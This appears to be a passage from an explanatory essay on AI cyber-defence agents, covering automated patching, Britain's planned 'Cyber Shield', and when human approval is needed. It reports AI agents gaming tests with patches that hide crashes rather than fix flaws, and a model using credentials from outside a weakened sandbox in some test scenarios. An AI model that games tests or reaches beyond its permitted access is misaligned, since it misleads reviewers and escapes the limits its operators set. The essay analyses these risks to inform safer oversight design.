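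A patch that hides the crash resembles specification gaming, since the systems kept trying until a patch passed the tests. But an agent that had misunderstood the flaw could produce the same patch. To distinguish gaming from misunderstanding, researchers would have to check whether the agent had identified the real cause and still chosen to hide the symptom.

Later systems test their own work more rigorously. *P2Patch* (2026) describes one that attacks its own patches and strengthens them. The system produced acceptable repairs for 98 of 101 flaws. Its average coverage on independent tests of the repairs rose from 78 to 85 per cent. Some accepted patches can still be bypassed, so a human reviewer may approve a bad patch that passed every test.

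### Agents in 2026

The Cipher Brief reports that by 2026, AI tools were sorting security alerts for human operators and starting to propose patches. A person usually still reviewed a proposed patch before anyone installed it.

In July Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out plans for a national "Cyber Shield". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes red agents that would look for weaknesses and blue agents that would defend against threats in real time. Computer Weekly adds that they may not need human intervention to do this. The plan also called for AI that is reliable and explainable enough for people to use with confidence at scale. In November Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* offered companies a design for "governed, agentic defense". Neither the plan nor the design is evidence of how well such agents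 work.

NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. It quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs one method that works and usually doesn't care what else it breaks, but a defender has to keep the payroll running, and the payroll department may refuse to let an agent restart its server at the end of the month.

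### When an agent uses what it shouldn't

A small trading policy whose only outputs are 15 order sizes can't read someone's email. An agent that can write and run commands isn't limited in this way, so its scope depends on which files, accounts and machines it can reach.

Capable agents sometimes go beyond the scope they were given. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

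The large drop suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour substantially. But a defence agent may handle many incidents. If one handled 1,000 a month and went out of scope at the same rate, it would do so 31 times a month. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because the testers had weakened the sandbox and an ordinary network might offer fewer opportunities.

The result also doesn't establish that the model was scheming. An agent whose only goal is to finish its assigned task might use a password it finds because the password helps. That could still be misalignment, since the operator wanted the task done within certain limits. It is more worrying in a defender than in most software, because defenders often need broad access. According to CyberMaterial's summary, international guidance that the NCSC helped to write warns about agents with excessive access and says problems become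 harder to detect when agents act faster than people can review.

A language model small enough to respond within milliseconds would probably be worse at finding and using stray credentials. With a minute or more, a system can use a much more capable model and let it take several steps. This extra time makes cyber defence agents useful, but it also makes it possible for them to act outside their scope.

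### Human approval and reversible actions

The main argument for removing human approval is speed. Aubley argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) for letting AI detect and remedy threats at machine speed. Sinkewicz reports a similar concern in *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses* (2026) from the security expert Yagub Rahimov, but Rahimov sees no need to panic.

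The Cipher Brief's essay raises the same concern as Narayanan and Kapoor, that approval is often a formality. It cites a Microsoft programme in which American "digital escorts" entered changes to government cloud systems on behalf of engineers in China. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand the changes. If a reviewer can't judge an agent's work, the review adds delay but little safety.

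But removing the review may save less time than its critics expect. In the 2025 final, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, and building one very large program took most of that time. Companies also need time to release a patch in stages. If the whole process takes hours, a five-minute review adds little to the total.

The essay proposes distinguishing actions by whether someone can reverse them and how far their effects spread, and doesn't call for removing people everywhere. The hospital example shows why this could work well. A person might need ten minutes to decide what to do about the machine with a 70 per cent chance of infection.

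- **Waiting for approval** costs 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, on average, from the possible infection.
- **Isolating the machine at once** costs 10 × 0.5 = 5 points in lost service, even if it turns out to be clean.
- **Wiping the machine at once** costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 points on average, if wiping a clean machine destroys work worth 100.

A cyber defence agent should isolate a compromised machine immediately and let a person decide whether to wipe it. Isolation stops the attack from spreading from that machine, so the decision about wiping it is no longer urgent. A missile defence crew has no equivalent option, because only destroying or diverting the missile gives the crew more time. Cyber defence therefore needs fewer irreversible split-second decisions than you would expect from its short deadlines.

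Even a reversible action can do harm. Someone can reconnect all 50 of the hospital's machines, but the staff will still have lost an hour. For a machine with only a 2 per cent chance of infection, the expected loss from waiting ten minutes is 0.2 points, while the loss from isolating it is still 5. An attacker could also set off false alarms to make the defender shut down the hospital. Automatic actions need a limit on how many machines they affect, and they should expire after a set time unless a person renews them.

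An automatic rollback can also be mistaken and cause harm. During the 2016 final, Shellphish's system installed a patch and then received bad performance scores for all its other patched programs. It removed every patch, which caused more downtime and left the programs less secure. Shellphish blamed the contest's measurements for the low scores.

The rule also has to limit what the agent can do. If an agent is told to take only reversible actions but can reach an administrator's password, its compliance depends on its good behaviour. It is safer to give the agent an account that can isolate machines but can't wipe them, and to keep stronger credentials out of its reach. The Mythos results are a reason to test that separation rather than assume it holds.

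Automatic counterattacks would be too risky, because although a defender can reconnect its own machine, it can't undo an attack on someone else's network or control the reply. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, a 2015 essay, applies the flash war argument to defences that automatically attack the source of an intrusion. Even if people noticed the escalation in time, each side might fear that stopping first would leave it exposed.
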